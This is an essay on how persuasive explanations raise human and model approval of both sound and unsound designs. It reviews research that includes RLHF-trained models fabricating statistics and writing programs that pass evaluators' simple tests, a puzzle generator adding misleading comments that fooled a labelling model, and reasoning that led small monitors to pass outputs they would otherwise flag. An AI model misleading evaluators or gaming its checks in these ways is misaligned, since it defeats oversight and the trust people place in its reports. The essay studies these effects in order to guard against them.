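Keeping people from learning the outcome is more reliable than asking them to ignore it. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting patent decisions into stages, so that people judge the problem before they see the invention. He calls his proposals the only known means of eliminating the effect. His first experiment suggests how much judgements could change. Participants who hadn't seen the solution were 52 percentage points less likely to find the baseball obvious than those who had, and 36 points less likely to find the lure obvious. The drawback is that people also lose whatever they could properly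 have learned from seeing the answer.

A laboratory can avoid most of that problem by using two engineers. One, who does not know how the trial went, writes down how likely the design is to be sound. The other works out how often an unsound design would pass the same trial. The laboratory can then combine the two figures as in the cooling example, which counts the success only once and gives it roughly the right weight.

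## How a persuasive explanation can produce approval

An engineer who never learns the result of a trial can still come to approve of a design because someone explains it well. Her approval is manufactured if the same explanation would have persuaded her to approve a faulty design.

### Assuming a claim in order to explain it

An engineer explaining how an odd cooling system works has to suppose, at least for a while, that it does work. According to *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), supposing this may be enough to make her more confident that it does. The paper reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after they had to explain why it might be, or just imagine it.

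In Koehler's account, people doing such a task temporarily treat the claim as true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. This changes how they picture the problem, weigh evidence and look for further information. Other possibilities are at a disadvantage because people don't consider them in the same way. An engineer who has spent an hour working out why a design keeps a factory cool may not have considered why it might stop doing so.

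The psychologist Hirt describes research in which people who explained how a hypothetical outcome could come about then thought it more likely than people who hadn't explained it. Unlike hindsight bias, this effect doesn't require the outcome to have happened.

Koehler's review covers explanations that people produce themselves, but designers are often given theirs. Tešić and Hahn say more generally that providing an explanation raises confidence, and that people are more likely to believe simple explanations. Simplicity is a doubtful guide to the truth about machine-made designs. The true account of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit involved the quirks of one chip and parts with no connection to the rest, so people might well have found a simple false account more convincing.

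### The feeling of having understood

A good explanation often ends in an "aha" moment, when everything suddenly seems to fit. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether that feeling makes people believe things. They showed 300 participants factual statements that each contained an anagram. Solving the anagram gave no evidence that the statement was true, but participants gave it a higher truth rating if they had solved the anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was strongest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an aha moment.

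The team then ran larger experiments, reported in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022). Participants saw an unfinished claim such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the missing word scrambled underneath as "oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to unscramble it, and then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In a sample of 1,500 people, the average rating was 7.21 when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In a second sample of 1,500, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52.

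Participants reported the aha moment after rating the claim, so some may have reported an insight because they agreed with the claim. Another experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94. People who solved it on its own, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim, gave an average of 5.98, about the same as the 5.97 from people who rated each claim before solving any anagram for that trial. The analysis included only 676 of the 1,564 people recruited, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

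Feelings of insight have some value, since people in all these experiments had more aha moments with anagrams they had solved correctly. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that false insights induced by misleading hints felt weaker than true ones. But a designer who has just understood an odd machine has only one feeling and nothing to compare it with. A ten-second pause probably won't help her either because, unlike the participants' insight about the spelling of a word, hers is about the design itself and may return whenever she thinks about it.

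In an article for the British Psychological Society, Warren quotes the 2020 team's warning that presentations, news articles and advertising "may seek to exploit experiences of insight as a tool of persuasion". An AI system's explanation of its own work could persuade people in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Explanations can also draw attention away from faults. Suppose a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If an AI model classifies the review as positive and highlights only the opening sentence as its reason, a busy reader may stop there and miss the complaint.

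*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied this kind of advice with 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose examples on which the AI model was roughly as accurate as people working alone, so that a person and the model could each correct some of the other's mistakes.

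On the beer reviews, people who saw the model's verdict and confidence got 89% right, and people who also saw highlighted reasons got 88%. The totals were nearly equal because the reasons made people more likely to accept the verdict, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The LSAT questions showed a similar pattern. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the model's reasons improved accuracy on its mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

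That model could only highlight words, so people had to write the explanations for the LSAT questions. Language models now write fluent arguments, with similar results on some tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

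People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they weren't more accurate. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. Agreement seemed to drop again when the explanations were extremely persuasive, so people may resist being pushed to agree, and a calm explanation of a bad design could be more dangerous than an enthusiastic one.

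*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI model's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

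The same team found nearly the opposite with LSAT questions. Eighty people were shown answers from ChatGPT-5, which had answered 60% of the questions correctly. Those who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read the model's explanations got 72.5%, which was better than the model. When the model was wrong, those who read its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers.

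Each group had only 20 people, but this is still good evidence that fluent explanations can help people catch errors. An argument about a short text may be easier to check than an argument about a pattern of shapes, because the reader can compare it with the text line by line. If that is the reason, a designer can more safely rely on an explanation of how a program's rules interact than on an assurance that a coil won't wear out.

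### Explanations selected by training

The explanations in these studies may have misled people only by accident, but training on approval can select for persuasiveness itself. Farquhar and colleagues warned of this danger in agents that argue for their own actions.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in ordinary training on human feedback. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards that imitated human ratings. They rewarded another for writing programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This was a fair imitation of human approval, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

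The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Training barely improved the models' work, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a task-specific reward, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward based on general chatbot ratings. For wrong programs, approval rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

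After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluators' checks.

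Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for work that was actually correct instead, their results improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

The models were small and the evaluators had limited time, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the incentive remains wherever developers train on approval. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that training on human feedback made models assert claims more often, especially claims that their own internal estimates gave little support. Deceptive claims increased more when the model had no information about a feature than when its information showed that the feature was missing. A designer who asks about something nobody has tested may therefore get an especially unreliable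 answer.

### What an approval is worth

Explanations can increase approval of both sound and unsound solutions, so the important measure is the difference between the two approval rates. Suppose a laboratory has 200 surprising solutions, half of them sound, and its engineers judge them under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sound solutions approved | Unsound solutions approved | Chance that an approved solution is sound |
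|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 10% | 40 / (40 + 10) = 80% |
| Moderately informative explanations | 95% | 30% | 95 / (95 + 30) = 76% |
| Explanations that persuade almost regardless | 95% | 90% | 95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51% |

Moderately informative explanations make each approval slightly less reliable, but the laboratory might still want them because the engineers approve 55 more sound solutions along with 20 more unsound ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if mistakes do little harm or a later test will catch them, but not if a single mistake could wreck a fusion reactor. A rejection also becomes much stronger evidence that a solution is unsound. Without explanations, 60 of the 150 solutions the engineers reject are sound, compared with only 5 of 75 when they have these explanations.

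When explanations persuade the engineers almost regardless of whether a solution is sound, they approve the same 95 sound solutions along with 90 unsound ones. A solution had a 50% chance of being sound before anyone judged it, and approval raises that only to 51%. The engineers may be just as sincere as before, and every explanation of a sound design may be true.

The engineers could detect the problem by counting their approvals, but not by asking themselves how convinced they feel. If experience suggests that about half of such designs fail, and the engineers approve more than nine in ten, they are approving too many. They could also mix in some designs that the laboratory already knows to be unsound, and have the AI system explain those too. The share of these unsound designs that they approve is an estimate of the second rate in the table. The estimate may be too low, because a known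 fault is probably easier to spot than one nobody has found.

The same calculation can be done with less tidy figures from a real experiment. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems themselves.

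| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures are slightly more favourable than that, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and an accepted answer became slightly more likely to be right. But with 25 people in each group, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements, so the experiment is too small to show whether one-sided explanations do harm. In every row, acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right, because these participants could seldom tell right answers from wrong ones.

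### Two explainers on opposite sides

When people hear from only one explainer, true explanations seem to have at best a small persuasive advantage over false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had several leading language models argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's average belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Arguments against the theories did produce more of the very large changes in belief, but participants rated the model as more informative when it had argued for a conspiracy.

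Adding an opponent, as debate does, is meant to give truth a bigger advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. In a debate, two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single model, which argued for one answer that was wrong half the time. A tool marked quotations that really appeared in the story, and the word limit was the same in both conditions.

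Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Language-model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. The researchers made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. An opponent can point out a missing fact or a misleading quotation, and a skilled opponent will do so more often.

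This is encouraging for designers, who could have one model argue that a solution is sound and another that it is an exploit. But every question in the experiment had two possible answers, one clearly correct, and the debaters could quote a text that contained the evidence. With a new machine, both debaters may miss the fault, as when several Go programs of similar design miss the same refutation. A debate can show which side better withstands its opponent's criticism, but it can't rule out a better objection that neither side raised.

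Other ways of presenting both sides have had mixed results. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote both the case for and the case against, and people accepted fewer wrong answers than with no explanation. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, this made people less inclined to follow bad advice, but it also helped them less when the advice was good. In the main study, it did not significantly change overall accuracy.

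### Withholding the explanation

A simpler remedy is to hide the explanation from whoever judges the solution. This worked for ACES, a program Julien Pourcel's team built to write varied Python puzzles. Dharna and colleagues report that one language model wrote each puzzle and its solution, and another read the code and decided which of ten programming skills the puzzle required. ACES stored the puzzles in an archive with a place for every combination of skills and tried to fill as many places as possible.

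In one test, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The puzzle generator began to put detailed comments at the top of its code, listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code underneath was a simple, unrelated script, but the labelling model copied the skills from the comments. Most places in the archive filled up, and ACES seemed to be producing a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

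Pourcel's team then removed the comments from the code they gave the labelling model, so it had to base its labels on what the code did. The comments had served as a persuasive explanation, although the judge was a model and nobody had set out to mislead it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found a related problem in models that monitor other models. Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can lead a small monitor to pass what it would otherwise flag, but the reasoning rarely misled a stronger one.

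An explanation can't produce approval in a judge who hasn't seen it. The solution itself may still be misleading, like the hard-to-read programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Withholding explanations also deprives judges of help. Without them, participants in the LSAT study would have been 24 percentage points less accurate, and Mario Krenn's physicists needed days of discussion to see why their program's design wasn't a mistake.

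A laboratory can partly guard against the influence of a persuasive explanation by having an engineer record a verdict before reading it. If she then changes her mind, she writes down which claim changed it, and somebody checks that claim. Checking a specific claim takes little time. If she can't name one, she has probably responded to the explanation's general tone, and her first verdict is the better evidence.

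### Asking somebody new

A new judge can correct for the first judge's attachment to a design and for the effect of hearing the same case many times. But if both judges read the same explanation, its weaknesses may mislead them both.

The question-answering rewards in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were based on other people's ratings, but the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after training. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive single advisers made judge models less accurate, even when those judges' preferences had not been used to select the arguments. Approval from ten people who read the same explanation is therefore much weaker evidence for a design than approval from ten people who each examined it separately.

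Fresh judges are more useful when they bring new information. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of the model's arguments for a conspiracy theory. Approval won by a persuasive explanation therefore needn't last once somebody supplies the facts, but with a surprising design, somebody has to discover those facts first.

### Checks that ignore the explanation

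People can learn how far to trust an explainer if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

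Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation soon learned whether the assistant was reliable. The helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Students who didn't get this feedback learned almost nothing about the assistant's reliability from five conversations. The helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

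A designer can learn the explainer's record from such feedback, but an explainer with a good record can still be wrong about the next design. The record may also come from easier problems, since problems with known answers are ones people could already solve. The designer has to test a particular solution to find out whether the explainer is right about it.

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a designer can use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. If the designer states what a program should do as a theorem and the checker accepts a proof of it, the program does what the theorem states, provided that the checker works and the theorem describes the program accurately. The designer needn't understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it.

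The theorem may still leave out part of what the designer wanted. Suppose it states only that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. To rule this out, the designer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People still have to judge whether the theorem captures the designer's intention, but a theorem is usually much shorter than the program and easier to read. If the AI system also writes the theorem, the designer should read it before reading the system's explanation of it.

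An exhaustive test gives similar certainty when there are few enough inputs, as Babak Hodjat's team showed with the multiplexer. A proof about a physical machine can cover only a mathematical model of it, so designers have to rely on trials and replications. A replication on a different chip would have shown that Thompson's circuit depended on the original one. But a replication can miss errors caused by anything it shares with the original test. Two teams testing Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking software in the same faulty simulator would both have recorded perfect landings.
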